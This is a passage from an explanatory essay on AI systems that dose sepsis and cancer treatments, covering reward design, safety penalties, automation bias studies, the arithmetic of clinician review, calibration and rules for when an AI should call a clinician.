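If a patient's chance of survival is *p*, the expected score (ignoring the 0.99) is 100*p* − 100(1 − *p*), or 200*p* − 100. Nothing else about the patient's future affects the score. It is 100 for a patient who goes home well, and also for one who needs dialysis for life, can no longer live alone, or dies on day 91.

In an invented example, one dosing plan gives an 81% chance of survival and leaves 30% of survivors with lasting kidney damage, while another gives an 80% chance and leaves 5% of survivors with it. The plans score 62 and 60, so the AI Clinician would recommend the first. Only some patients would agree with that choice.

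Festor and colleagues note in their paper on levels of autonomy that large volumes of fluid can improve circulation now but raise the risk of kidney failure later.

The reward also doesn't account for patients who would prefer less aggressive care. Komorowski and colleagues excluded from the data patients whose treatment had been withdrawn, because their doctors were no longer trying to maximise survival and the program would have learned spurious doses from their records. That made sense for their purpose, but it means the program learned almost entirely from care aimed at survival.

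In their 2019 reply to critics, Komorowski and colleagues defend 90-day survival as "what matters to patients", but they argue mainly against short-term goals. They cite trials in which pursuing better blood pressure, urine output or oxygen levels was associated with worse long-term survival, and they say experienced doctors warn juniors against making the numbers look good. This is a strong reason to prefer survival to blood pressure as a goal, but it does not justify giving disability no weight.

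Other researchers have chosen different objectives for much the same data. *Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Decision Support in Critical Care* describes an earlier sepsis model designed to reduce deaths in hospital. *Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment* defines seven alternative rewards based on the criteria doctors use to diagnose sepsis, and gives points during treatment as the patient improves. *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (2026) derives the objective from clinical notes, which raises the question of whose preferences the notes record.

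Sometimes the available data determine the goal. The second database used for the AI Clinician did not include survival at 90 days, so Komorowski and colleagues used death in hospital instead, a measure that counts a patient who leaves hospital to die in a hospice as a success.

### Safety rules are judgements too

A program rewarded for patients' survival can still recommend doses that would alarm a doctor. In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) used expert opinion and the medical literature to define four types of unsafe decision. They then counted how often clinicians in the Boston records had made them.

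| Unsafe decision | Times the situation arose | Clinicians made the decision |
|---|---|---|
| No vasopressor and little or no fluid, with mean arterial pressure below 55 | 29,089 | 54% |
| Maximum vasopressor, with pressure above 95 | 118,869 | 2.5% |
| No fluid, with low pressure and signs of too little fluid in the circulation | 661 | 54% |
| Maximum fluid, with normal pressure and signs of too much fluid already | 9,409 | 37% |

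Overall, clinicians made one of these decisions at 21,489 of 984,269 points in the records. The original AI Clinician would have done so at 20,079. Festor and colleagues then retrained the program with a penalty of 30 points for each unsafe decision, and the number fell to 18,929, 12% below the clinicians. This 12% measures only how many fewer rules were broken, because they did not assess whether patients did better after the "safe" decisions.

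The rules are open to dispute. If clinicians broke the first rule more than half the time, either intensive care is very careless or the rule often labels reasonable care as unsafe. Festor and colleagues accept that doctors probably made some of the "unsafe" decisions on purpose. A doctor may tolerate low blood pressure in a patient who is otherwise fairly well, or keep it high after a certain kind of brain haemorrhage.

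The size of the penalty is also a judgement. If survival and death were still worth plus and minus 100, they were 200 points apart, so a 30-point penalty equalled a 15-percentage-point change in the chance of survival. Festor and colleagues chose 30 by trial and error because it was enough to change the program's recommendations. They applied the same penalty to all four decisions, although leaving very low blood pressure untreated may be worse than giving too much fluid. Despite the penalty, the program can still recommend an unsafe dose if the expected gain in survival is large enough.

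Jia, Lawton and colleagues (2021) studied a different danger, sudden changes in vasopressor dose, in *Safety-Driven Design of Machine Learning for Sepsis Treatment*. A sharp drop can make blood pressure collapse, and a sharp rise can disturb the heart's rhythm. They used a related neural-network model rather than the AI Clinician itself. Doctors had changed the dose by more than 0.75 micrograms per kilogram per minute in a single step for 3% of the 2,160 test patients, while the model would have done so for 35%. These are large changes, since doctors usually consider any dose above 0.5 high.

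Jia and colleagues gave the model information about the change from the previous dose and penalised large jumps during training, which cut the rate of sudden changes to 8%. They required sudden changes to be "close to clinician practice" and judged that 8% met this requirement, though it is still nearly three times the doctors' rate. Using doctors' habits as the standard is cautious, but it conflicts slightly with the reason for building such models, which is that doctors' present dosing is probably not the best.

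### Can old records show that the doses are good?

Even someone who accepts survival as the only goal may doubt that the AI Clinician's doses would achieve it. Komorowski and colleagues estimated the value of clinicians' treatment at 56.9 points and the program's at 84.5. By the rough formula above, survival would rise from 78% to 92%, which means that better dosing of two familiar treatments would prevent nearly two thirds of deaths. This is hard to believe, because they also report that attempts to reduce sepsis deaths with new treatments had failed for 10 to 15 years.

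The estimate is indirect because nobody had received the program's doses. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023) explains that past records cannot show what would have happened to patients under a different policy. Komorowski and colleagues used a method that gives more weight to patients whose doctors chose what the program would have chosen. There may be few such patients. If a doctor had an 80% chance of agreeing with the program at each four-hour step, their choices would match through all 18 steps of a 72-hour record for only about 2% of patients.

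The method can also produce absurd results. Jeter and colleagues found that a policy of giving no drugs at all usually scored better than real doctors. Komorowski and colleagues replied in 2019 that this score reflects only patients who received no drugs, who were the healthiest. They added that the AI Clinician could not be benefiting in the same way, because it recommends vasopressors more often than doctors gave them. This is a fair answer to the specific criticism, but it confirms that a policy's score can depend heavily on which patients happened to receive the treatment it recommends.

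Another problem is that doctors give more vasopressor to patients who look sicker. If the record omits whatever worried the doctor, high doses will appear to cause the deaths they were meant to prevent. Komorowski and colleagues also reported that mortality was lowest when the doses given matched the program's, but those patients may have been easier to treat.

The four-hour step is another weakness, because noradrenaline acts fast. Komorowski and colleagues concede that the step is coarse, and they wrote in 2019 that the system was "nowhere near ready" to be a medical device. By 2021 its developers were preparing to evaluate it with current patients, and researchers have since studied in simulation how doctors react to its advice. *Beyond Prediction* (2025), a review, describes an assessment of whether the system could work in emergency departments. Fewer than 1% of patients there had complete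 data by the sixth hour, and 49% received no treatment. The assessment does not show whether the system's doses save lives.

### McDougall's case for value-flexible systems

McDougall (2019), in *Computer knows best?*, argues that better data would not settle which goal to pursue. Her example is Watson for Oncology, an IBM program that ranked cancer treatments for doctors by how long patients could expect to survive free of disease. McDougall objects that patients want different things from treatment, and that a ranked list can look like the right answer when it is right for only one goal. Medicine spent decades moving away from "doctor knows best" towards decisions that doctor and patient share, and she fears that such programs could reverse this.

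McDougall thinks the patient's values should determine the ranking, so letting the patient choose the third option from the list comes too late. She therefore calls for "value-flexible" systems, in which each patient's goals would drive the recommendation. Building in a community's shared values would not be enough, since two members of the same community may want different treatments. She also thinks such a system could improve on present practice by prompting doctors to ask patients what they want.

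The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci replied that advice and decisions are separate tasks. He told DataEthics that patients ought to be involved in decisions about their care, but not in producing evidence-based advice. This separation works well for a program that lists the likely benefits and side effects of each treatment, but less well for one that recommends a dose. A recommended rate of noradrenaline already combines the evidence with a goal, and neither the doctor nor the patient can separate the two by looking at the number. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a 2026 review, distinguishes programs that forecast a patient's need for fluid or response to it from programs that learn a sequence of treatment decisions. Doctors can use a forecast to pursue many different goals, but a learned dosing policy already has a goal built in.

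Another reply is that clinicians impose values too. A doctor who aims for a pressure of 65 rarely discusses the alternatives, and McDougall accepts that few clinicians consistently involve patients in decisions. Software is easier to challenge in one respect, because anyone can read its design. The AI Clinician's design deducts 100 points for a death, and no doctor could state their own weights so exactly. But doctors differ, and a patient can argue with one or ask to see another, while a program used in a hundred hospitals applies the same weights in all of them.

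Debrabander and Mertes (2021), in *Watson, autonomy and value flexibility*, suggest making the dispute partly empirical. Borrowing from research on patient decision aids, they propose measuring whether patients end up with treatment that fits their own values. A program with a fixed goal might do better or worse on this test than hurried doctors.

The noradrenaline loops show that adjustable goals are technically possible. Recalculating the AI Clinician's policy for a new reward would take little computing, because the model has only 750 states and 25 treatments. Getting the data is harder. A program cannot weigh disability against survival unless hospitals record who became disabled, and the AI Clinician's second database did not even include who was alive after 90 days.

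### Two patients with the same tumour

Cancer treatment shows why dosing goals need to be adjustable. In *Using Artificial Intelligence to Prescribe Cancer Drugs and Perform Other Tasks*, Chen and Gale point out that patients may care more about quality of life, time out of hospital or cost than about longer survival, the aim of most guidelines.

Ruth and Daniel are hypothetical patients with the same incurable tumour. A program correctly predicts the same effects for both of them. The numbers in this example are invented.

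| Dose of chemotherapy | Months with few side effects | Months with severe side effects | Total survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 6 | 8 | 14 months |
| Reduced | 9 | 3 | 12 months |

Let *w* be the worth of a month with severe side effects, compared with 1 for a month with few. The full dose is then worth 6 + 8*w* and the reduced dose 9 + 3*w*. Ruth wants as much time as she can get and puts *w* at 0.9, so the full dose is worth 13.2 to her and the reduced dose 11.7. Daniel dreads spending his last year exhausted and sick and puts *w* at 0.4, so the full dose is worth 9.2 to him and the reduced dose 10.2. Ruth should get the full dose and Daniel the reduced one, although their tumours and predicted outcomes are identical.

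The two doses are equally good when *w* is 0.6. A program that maximises survival in effect sets *w* to 1 for everybody, so it would give Daniel the full dose. Its developers may never have thought about side effects, but leaving them out has the same result as deciding that they don't matter.

Real patients' preferences are harder to describe with a single number. Daniel may find after the first cycle that the side effects are more bearable than he feared. Ruth may care mostly about reaching her daughter's wedding in 13 months, so the extra two months would matter much more to her before the wedding than after it. A value-flexible program would have to collect patients' preferences again as treatment went on.

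### When the goal can still be changed

At level 1, a doctor can correct for the program's goal at each dose. Daniel's oncologist sees the suggested full dose, knows what Daniel wants, and prescribes less. This depends on the oncologist knowing what the program is designed to achieve. A suggestion that differs from the doctor's own plan may reflect better evidence or a different goal, and the doctor can't tell which from the dose alone.

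At level 2, if the supervising clinician can change the dose but not the goal, the software will go back to dosing for the original goal as soon as it resumes control.

From level 3 upward nobody reviews each dose, so somebody has to settle the goal before treatment starts. Daniel has time to discuss it. A patient in septic shock usually does not, and agreeing in advance to a series of later doses raises its own problems of consent. The goal may also change during treatment. A family might arrive on the second day and explain that the patient had never wanted prolonged intensive care. A level 3 pump that alerts staff only when its predictions are uncertain would not sound an alarm, because the blood pressure would be no harder to predict. Staff would have to know that the goal needed changing, and the pump would need a control for changing it. At level 4 there would be no staff to change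 it, and the pump would keep dosing towards the original goal, against the patient's wishes.

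## Can a clinician who approves or watches AI doses control them?

Daniel's oncologist controls the software because she knows why its suggestion is wrong for him and what dose would be better. Festor's scale assumes clinicians have this kind of control at levels 1 and 2. In experiments, intensive care doctors stopped most grossly wrong doses, but they also rejected a lot of sound advice, and they worked in easier conditions than those on a busy ward.

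The main threat to a clinician's control is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when other evidence shows the advice is wrong. It can lead a clinician to accept a bad suggestion at level 1, and at level 2 it can also lead them to miss a bad dose because the pump has raised no alarm.

### Doctors' doses move towards the AI's

Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, asked 86 intensive care doctors to prescribe fluid and vasopressor for patients with sepsis. Each doctor prescribed for 16 patients, who were described on a computer screen. For some patients the doctors saw only the clinical data. For others they also saw the doses other doctors had chosen, an AI's suggested doses, or the AI's doses with a simple explanation listing the patient data behind them. The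 study used the AI Clinician as its example.

When doctors saw the AI's suggestion, their prescriptions differed from those made without advice by an average of 90 millilitres an hour for fluids and 0.05 micrograms per kilogram per minute for vasopressors. With an explanation added, the differences were 85 and 0.05, so the explanation had no visible effect. The doctors can't have studied it for long, because they spent about 80 seconds on each patient with or without it.

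Peers' doses shifted prescriptions by 70 and 0.04, which was not statistically significant. Nagendran and colleagues conclude that the AI influenced doctors more than their peers did. This evidence is weak because the gap is small and the AI and the peers recommended different doses.

On average, trainees rated their likelihood of using such a system at only 2.55 out of 5, and senior doctors at 2.16. But a doctor's attitude to AI did not predict how closely they followed its advice, so a hospital can't rely on sceptical staff to check that advice carefully.

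The doctors were not necessarily wrong to change their doses. Nobody knows the right dose for these patients, and the AI's dose may have been better.

### Safe and unsafe advice at a simulated bedside

In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (2025), Festor, Nagendran and colleagues tested doctors with deliberately unsafe AI advice in a simulation suite at Imperial College London. The room had a mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart, a screen showing the AI's advice, and a researcher playing the nurse. Thirty-eight intensive care doctors each saw six patients with sepsis. For each patient, the doctor chose a dose of fluid and noradrenaline for the next hour, then saw the AI's recommendation and could change the prescription. Finally, the doctor said whether they would stop the AI's dose if a machine were about to give it automatically.

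The researchers had written all the recommendations themselves. Four of the six were safe, and the other two were extreme underdoses or overdoses, such as a large increase in vasopressor for a patient whose blood pressure was already high.

| Recommendation | Number | Doctor would stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 76 | 83% |
| Safe | 152 | 29% |

About 13 of the 76 unsafe doses would therefore have gone ahead. The 92% rejection rate in the study's abstract is higher because it also counts doctors who asked for a senior opinion without stopping the dose. Festor and colleagues reason that a senior doctor would probably have stopped it, which is plausible if one is available in time.

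The nurse also followed a script to try to talk each doctor out of their decision on one unsafe dose. Nearly all kept to their decision, but two junior doctors gave in and accepted a dose they had just said they would stop.

A doctor can refuse an unsafe dose and still be influenced by it. Festor and colleagues measured influence like this:

influence = (final dose − initial dose) / (advised dose − initial dose)

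If a doctor starts at 0.10, the AI advises 0.50 and the doctor ends at 0.18, the influence is 0.2 because the doctor moved a fifth of the way to the AI's dose. If the AI had advised 0.15, the same influence would have moved the dose by only 0.01. In the experiment, influence did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe advice, but vasopressor doses moved by 0.08 on average after unsafe advice and by 0.01 after safe advice. Fluid rates showed the opposite pattern, moving by 40 millilitres an hour after unsafe advice and 80 after safe advice. The doctors who moved most after unsafe advice also tended to ask for a second opinion, so at least some seem to have sensed a problem.

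The 83% is encouraging, but the figure would probably be lower on a real ward. Festor and colleagues say that their extreme definition of "unsafe" may have made the errors easier to catch. The doctors were under no time pressure, knew that nobody had yet tested the AI on current patients, and saw a bad recommendation in a third of cases. They also wore eye-tracking glasses, which probably reminded them that they were being studied.

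### Explanations did not rescue doctors from bad advice

Developers often hope that explanations will help doctors spot faulty advice. The screen in the simulation showed four explanations at once: the predicted change in the risk of death, the patient data that mattered most, the past patients who had most influenced the program, and how far the recommended dose outscored the alternatives.

The eye-tracking glasses gave usable data for 19 of the 38 doctors. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) counted these doctors' fixations, the times their eyes came to rest, on each part of the room. The doctors looked at the AI's screen more when its advice was unsafe, with an average of 962 fixations against 704 for safe advice. Nearly all of the extra fixations were on the recommended dose. Each explanation got about 94 fixations when the advice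 was unsafe and 75 when it was safe, but the study was too small to confirm that difference. The doctors did not look back at the chart or the monitor more often after unsafe advice.

The doctors seem to have judged the dose by comparing it with their own. A doctor who has just prescribed 0.10 doesn't need a list of influential variables to see that 0.50 is strange. This comparison works well for extreme errors, but less well for a dose that is moderately wrong, or for one that looks strange because the program has found something the doctor missed.

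The doctors' opinions of the explanations were a poor guide to how much they used them. They rated the explanations 3.2 on a scale from 0 to 4, but the ones a doctor rated as useful were not the ones that doctor had looked at most.

Other experiments had similar results. Nagendran and colleagues (2023) cite a study of a tool for choosing psychiatric drugs, in which explanations did not protect clinicians from deliberately poor recommendations. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues, in which biased AI advice made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate and visual explanations did not correct this. There is also some evidence that explanations can do harm. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports an experiment with skin images and suggests that the mere presence of an explanation can be too persuasive.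 This is plausible, because a program can explain a wrong answer as fluently as a right one.

### Training did not prevent automation bias

Doctors may need to understand AI better. Ihsan Qazi and colleagues tested physicians trained in AI in a randomised trial of diagnosis, not dosing, which *NEJM AI* published in 2026. The preprint, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, describes 44 physicians in Pakistan who had each completed a 20-hour course on AI, which included how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients and could consult advice from ChatGPT if they wanted. Half the physicians could see its ordinary advice. For the other half, the researchers had inserted serious errors into the advice on three patients.

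Physicians with the ordinary advice scored 84.9% for their diagnostic reasoning, and those with the flawed advice scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference averaged 14 percentage points across all six cases (confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the errors didn't lower scores in the three cases where the advice was sound, the loss in the three flawed cases was about twice as large. Consulting the AI was optional, and about 70% of physicians in both groups did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

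The trial had no group working without AI, so it can't show that flawed advice is worse than none. It also can't show that the training was useless, since every physician had received it. But the physicians clearly still had substantial automation bias after 20 hours of training.

Doses could be easier or harder to check than diagnoses. A doctor can compare a dose with a usual range, while a language model's diagnosis comes with an argument that can persuade the doctor even if the diagnosis is wrong. But a wrong diagnosis often conflicts with something in the patient's history, and a dose that is 40% too high may not. Results vary widely even within diagnosis. In another experiment that Nagendran and colleagues cite, only 10% of 50 general practitioners correctly disagreed with wrong AI advice about a skin problem.

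### When a clinician sees the error and follows the advice anyway

A clinician may also suspect that a recommendation is wrong and still not reject it. The Shared CAIRE project, a British study of how AI advice affects clinicians, examined this pressure. Lawton, Porter and Habli (2025), in *Avoiding the AI ‘Off-Switch’*, report its results. Twenty-one hospital clinicians each held three mock consultations with actors as patients. Diabetes specialists had to decide whether to move a patient to insulin, and obstetricians whether to advise a caesarean. The AI was a mock-up with prepared answers, some of which conflicted with clinical guidance. The project compared six arrangements:

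| Arrangement | What the clinician receives |
|---|---|
| 1 | No AI output |
| 2 | A recommendation |
| 3 | Relevant information, such as the patient's risks, but no recommendation |
| 4 | The information and a recommendation |
| 5 | A decision that the AI and the patient have already agreed, to sign off or reopen |
| 6 | A record of the AI's conversation with the patient, plus recommendations, before the clinician's own conversation |

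Clinicians generally preferred arrangement 3. Bare recommendations made some of them doubt themselves. One obstetrician, whose mock AI favoured a vaginal birth against the guidance, kept wondering "am I barking up the wrong tree?" A diabetes specialist disagreed with advice to start insulin in a pregnant woman who had already talked to the AI. The specialist said it felt as if somebody had already made the decision, and the consultation would have to begin by undoing it. Every clinician who received a ready-made decision under arrangement 5 asked to see the patient rather than simply signing it off.

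Lawton and colleagues use the term "algorithmic deference" for following a recommendation that one believes to be second-best. They worry most about clinicians who do this to protect themselves from blame. Algorithmic deference differs from automation bias because the clinician already believes the recommendation is second-best, so better information would not prevent it. A hospital would have to make it safe for staff to disagree with the software, for example by stating in writing that it does not expect them to defer.

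The project measured opinions and experiences, so it does not show which arrangement catches the most errors. The 21 clinicians had three consultations each, which gave fewer than two consultations, on average, for each pairing of an arrangement with a scenario. Still, arrangement 3 suggests a different design for dosing software. A screen could show the likely blood pressure at several rates of noradrenaline and let the doctor choose, instead of recommending one rate.

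### The arithmetic of review

A reviewer can do harm as well as good. *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) recorded both kinds of mistake with the same AI model: physicians trusted a wrong output in 67 cases and distrusted a correct one in 37. When a doctor rejects a safe dose, the replacement may be worse. Whether review makes patients safer overall depends on four quantities:

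- *u* is the share of the AI's doses that are unsafe.
- *d* is the share of these that the clinician catches.
- *r* is the share of safe doses that the clinician wrongly rejects.
- *b* is the share of the clinician's replacement doses that are harmful.

If every unsafe dose that the clinician catches gets a safe replacement, then:

harmful doses given = u(1 − d) + (1 − u) × r × b

The first part counts the AI errors that the clinician misses, and the second counts the errors the clinician introduces. The table applies the formula to 10,000 doses from each of two hypothetical AIs. For both, clinicians reject 10% of safe doses, and 1.5% of their replacement doses are harmful.

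| | AI with 2% unsafe doses, 60% caught | AI with 0.5% unsafe doses, 30% caught |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe doses from the AI | 200 | 50 |
| Unsafe doses that get past the clinician | 80 | 35 |
| Safe doses the clinician rejects | 980 | 995 |
| Harmful replacements | 15 | 15 |
| Harmful doses given | 95 (0.95%) | 50 (0.5%) |

With the less accurate AI, review cuts harmful doses from 2% to about 0.95%. With the more accurate one, the clinician prevents 15 harmful doses and causes 15, so review adds work without reducing the number of harmful doses. The example assumes that clinicians catch a smaller share of errors when errors are rarer, which is likely if they come to trust the system.

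Review reduces the number of harmful doses only if *u* × *d* is greater than (1 − *u*) × *r* × *b*. If only 0.1% of the AI's doses were unsafe, and *r* and *b* stayed the same, even a clinician who caught every error would prevent 10 harmful doses in 10,000 but cause 15. Review can't cause more harmful doses than it prevents if the clinician rejects unsafe doses more readily than safe ones and the replacements are at least as safe as the AI's doses. The case for removing the reviewer therefore requires evidence that the AI doses better than the clinician who would overrule it, not just that the AI's error rate is low.

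Good detection doesn't guarantee a benefit either. The doctors in the simulation caught 83% of unsafe doses but rejected 29% of safe ones. At those rates, if 1.5% of replacement doses were harmful, review would leave 0.77% of doses harmful with the less accurate AI and 0.52% with the more accurate one. For the more accurate AI, that is slightly worse than no review. Physicians in the hospital insulin trial by Ying and colleagues rejected only about 1% of recommendations, so they can have introduced very few errors but may not have caught many.

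The formula counts every harmful dose equally. But a tenfold overdose can kill, while a clinician's poor replacement might cause an hour of slightly low blood pressure. If clinicians are best at catching extreme errors, review can be worthwhile even when the number of harmful doses stays the same. The formula also treats every rejection of a safe dose as a mistake. That would include the oncologist's decision to reduce Daniel's dose, unless the definition of "safe" accounts for what the patient wants.

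The results are not reliable estimates for a real ward. The value of *b* is especially uncertain because doctors in the simulation prescribed very different doses for the same patient with the same information. Without an agreed correct dose, it is hard to say how many of those doses were harmful.

### Why watching may be harder than approving

At level 1, a clinician is asked to approve every dose, whereas at level 2 the clinician has to notice problems without being asked. The doctors in the simulation said whether they would stop an automatic dose, which is a level 2 decision, but the researchers asked them each time. Their 83% result is therefore better evidence about approving doses than about watching them.

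Unsafe doses would also be much rarer in practice than in the experiment, where each doctor encountered two within an hour. Suppose a pump changes the noradrenaline rate once a minute, and each change has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being unsafe. A nurse on a 12-hour shift would oversee 720 changes, and about half of shifts would contain no unsafe change. Nurses would find it hard to keep looking for something so rare, particularly with other patients to care for. Each uneventful shift would also give them more reason to trust the pump.

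Doctors also have little time to assess each dose change. The doctors with eye-tracking data spent an average of 5.4 minutes on each simulated patient. If a doctor spent that long on every change of noradrenaline, the drug would take effect and the pump would change the rate several more times before the doctor finished.

One advantage of watching is that the supervisor of a noradrenaline loop doesn't have to judge each dose, because the monitor shows its effect. If blood pressure is far too high, something is wrong, whatever the pump has calculated. But a loop can hide a problem. If a patient starts to bleed internally, the pump may keep the pressure at 65 for some time by giving more and more noradrenaline. A nurse who checks only the pressure would think the patient was stable. The warning sign is the rising dose, which nurses used to notice because they adjusted it themselves.

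### Ways to improve the check

Poor displays may explain these findings, and a better one might direct attention to the advice most likely to be wrong. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this in a preprint, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Seventy-two physicians trained in AI diagnosed six fictitious patients with optional advice from ChatGPT. The researchers had planted errors in the advice for three of the patients. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, along with a numerical rating and a traffic light for each piece of advice. The ratings came from three other language models. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

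This result is better than explanations have produced, though the trial can't show whether the traffic light or the general accuracy figure was responsible. The traffic light also relies on other AIs for part of the checking. If they make the same mistake as the first model, the physician sees a green light beside a wrong answer, which could be worse than no light. For a drug with well-known limits, it might be safer to base the signal on simple rules about dose ranges and sudden changes.

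Another proposal is for clinicians to choose a dose before they see the AI's. The doctors in the simulation did this, and it probably helped them to recognise extreme advice, but no comparison group saw the advice first. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, by Everett, Bunning and colleagues, did compare the two orders, in a study of diagnosis with 70 clinicians. According to *AI Consilium*, both orders improved diagnosis compared with conventional resources, though clinicians working with the AI did not clearly do better than the AI alone. So the evidence that judging first makes clinicians better at catching errors is still weak.

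Choosing a dose before seeing the software's also takes the time the software was supposed to save. That may be acceptable for one insulin plan a day, but nobody can work out a noradrenaline rate every minute to compare with the pump's. Instead, a nurse could write down once an hour the range they expect the rate to stay within, and investigate if it goes outside that range.

A third option is to review only risky doses, as Kobayati and colleagues did with large changes of insulin. In principle, this helps a great deal. The more accurate AI in the table gives 50 unsafe doses in 10,000. If a filter selects 500 doses for review, including 40 of the unsafe ones, errors are common enough among the reviewed doses to hold a clinician's attention. If the clinician catches 60% of them, and *r* and *b* are as before, about 27 harmful doses reach patients instead of 50, and the clinician has to check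 only 500 doses instead of 10,000.

The gain depends on the filter. Ten of the unsafe doses in this example never reach the clinician, and a filter based on the size of a change would miss a dose that should have changed but didn't. Selecting doses for review also doesn't ensure that anyone examines them critically. The clinical team in that insulin trial approved every change it reviewed. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) found a similar trade-off when an AI withheld its less certain predictions. Automation bias did less harm overall, but missed cases became more common. Every dose the filter lets through reaches the patient without a clinician checking it, so the system is already working at level 3 for those doses.

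## When should an AI that doses alone call a clinician?

At level 3, the software chooses which doses a clinician sees. It should escalate, meaning hand the case to a clinician, when the harm a clinician would prevent outweighs the burden of calling one. To apply this rule, the software needs a good estimate of how likely it is to be wrong, but that estimate tends to be least accurate for the patients who most need a clinician.

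### Calibration

An AI is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. If it estimates a 2% chance of harm for each of 1,000 doses, about 20 of them should cause harm. If 50 do, the AI is overconfident.

*When Confidence Fails* (Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) tested whether five language models' confidence matched their accuracy on 500 questions from Indian medical entrance exams. Only GPT-5 came close. It answered 82% to 84% of questions correctly and was slightly underconfident. In a second test, the researchers replaced the right answer with "insufficient information", and some models still chose wrong answers with high confidence. All five models are now old, and answering exam questions is different from setting doses. But the second result is more worrying than the first because missing information is routine in prescribing.

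Good calibration on average isn't enough. Suppose an AI doses 1,000 patients. For 950 of them the true chance of harm is 1%, and for the other 50, who have an unusual kidney disease, it is 5%. The AI estimates a 1.2% risk for every patient. About 12 patients are harmed, as predicted, so the AI is perfectly calibrated across the whole group. But it has understated the risk to the 50 by a factor of about four, and nothing in its output identifies them.

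Real models seem to have this problem. *MedBayes-Lite* (2025), which proposes a way for clinical models to hold back doubtful answers, says calibration is worst on ambiguous, severe and unfamiliar cases. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026), which studies models that read medical images, cites evidence that uneven calibration can make abstaining harmful for patients with under-represented conditions, even when the average error looks small. A hospital would therefore need to check a dosing system's calibration separately for groups such as patients with kidney failure.

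### A rule for escalation

The decision to escalate depends on four quantities:

- *p* is the chance that the AI's dose is harmful.
- *q* is the chance that the dose is still harmful after a clinician has reviewed the case.
- *H* is the size of the harm.
- *C* is the cost of calling, including the delay and the clinician's attention.

If the AI acts alone, the expected harm is *p* × *H*. If it calls, the expected harm is *q* × *H*, and the call itself costs *C*. Calling is better when *pH* is greater than *qH* + *C*, so the AI should escalate when:

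(p − q) × H > C

Suppose a harmful dose counts as a loss of 100 units, a call counts as a loss of 1, and a dose set by a clinician would have a 1% chance of causing harm. The AI should then call whenever *p*, the chance that its own dose would cause harm, is above 2%.

Now suppose the AI states a 1% risk when the true risk is 5%. It estimates that a clinician would do no better, so it acts alone, with an expected loss of 5 units. Calling would have reduced the expected loss to 2 units, 1 for the remaining risk and 1 for the call. The overconfidence therefore adds 3 units per case. Stating 5% when the true risk is 1% adds only 1 unit, for a needless call, though an overcautious AI could make that mistake very often.

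The threshold for *p* is *q* + *C*/*H*, so it moves with the values that somebody gives to harm and to attention. In these invented examples *q* stays at 1%:

| Situation | H | C | Call when p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 100 | 1 | 2% |
| A wrong dose could kill | 1,000 | 1 | 1.1% |
| A wrong dose would cause brief discomfort | 10 | 1 | 11% |
| One nurse covers the whole ward at night | 100 | 5 | 6% |

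Setting either number is an ethical choice. Setting *H* means deciding how much nausea is as bad as lasting kidney damage, a judgement like the one the AI Clinician's developers made when they scored only survival. Setting *C* means weighing one patient against another, because a nurse who answers a pump leaves somebody else's bedside. The last row has the uncomfortable implication that if a hospital cuts its night staff, under this rule the AI should call less often about patients who are in just as much danger. The arithmetic is sound, but a patient could fairly object that the hospital should have kept the second nurse.

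The rule also depends on *q*, so an AI in doubt should call only if the clinician is likely to do better. *Treatment Policy Learning in Multiobjective Settings with Fully Observed Outcomes* (2020) took this approach with an algorithm for choosing antibiotics, which could keep the cases where doctors were most likely to choose badly and defer the rest to them. On the cases it kept, the algorithm reduced ineffective treatment by 2.0% compared with doctors when it deferred 45% of cases, and by 3.1% when it deferred 85%.

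### Escalating in time

The simple rule considers one dose at a time, so it can fail when doses come in a series. Suppose a pump changes its rate every five minutes, and each change carries half a percentage point more risk than a clinician's would. With *H* at 100, a call would save only half a unit on each dose, so the pump never calls. Over an hour, the twelve doses lose 6 units, which could easily justify asking a clinician to take over.

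Joshi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2021) worked out a version of the rule for treatment over time in *Learning-to-defer for sequential medical decision-making under uncertainty*. At each step, their program compares calling a clinician now with letting the AI take one more step and then reconsidering. It calls if doing so now is likely enough to lead to a better long-term outcome, after subtracting a penalty for the call. They say experts in the field should set this penalty, and that it should be lower in critical care than in chronic care.

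The researchers tested the program on simulated adolescents with type 1 diabetes and changed the patients' characteristics during the day so that the original dosing policy no longer suited them. The program scored 36.9 for outcomes, against 13.2 for the AI alone and 34.2 for the "clinician", which was also a program. But it deferred in 40% of the 15-minute steps, or about 38 times a day, which is more than any parent or nurse could tolerate. The researchers had, however, made the AI unreliable on purpose.

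### Two ways of being unsure

A dosing system's recommendation can be uncertain because the patient is unlike those in its training data, such as a pregnant woman when the system was trained mostly on data from men. Researchers call this epistemic uncertainty, and more data about similar patients would reduce it. A recommendation can also be uncertain because good doctors disagree. For example, the evidence may not settle whether a patient in septic shock needs more fluid or more noradrenaline. This is aleatoric uncertainty, which in principle remains however many records the system is trained on.

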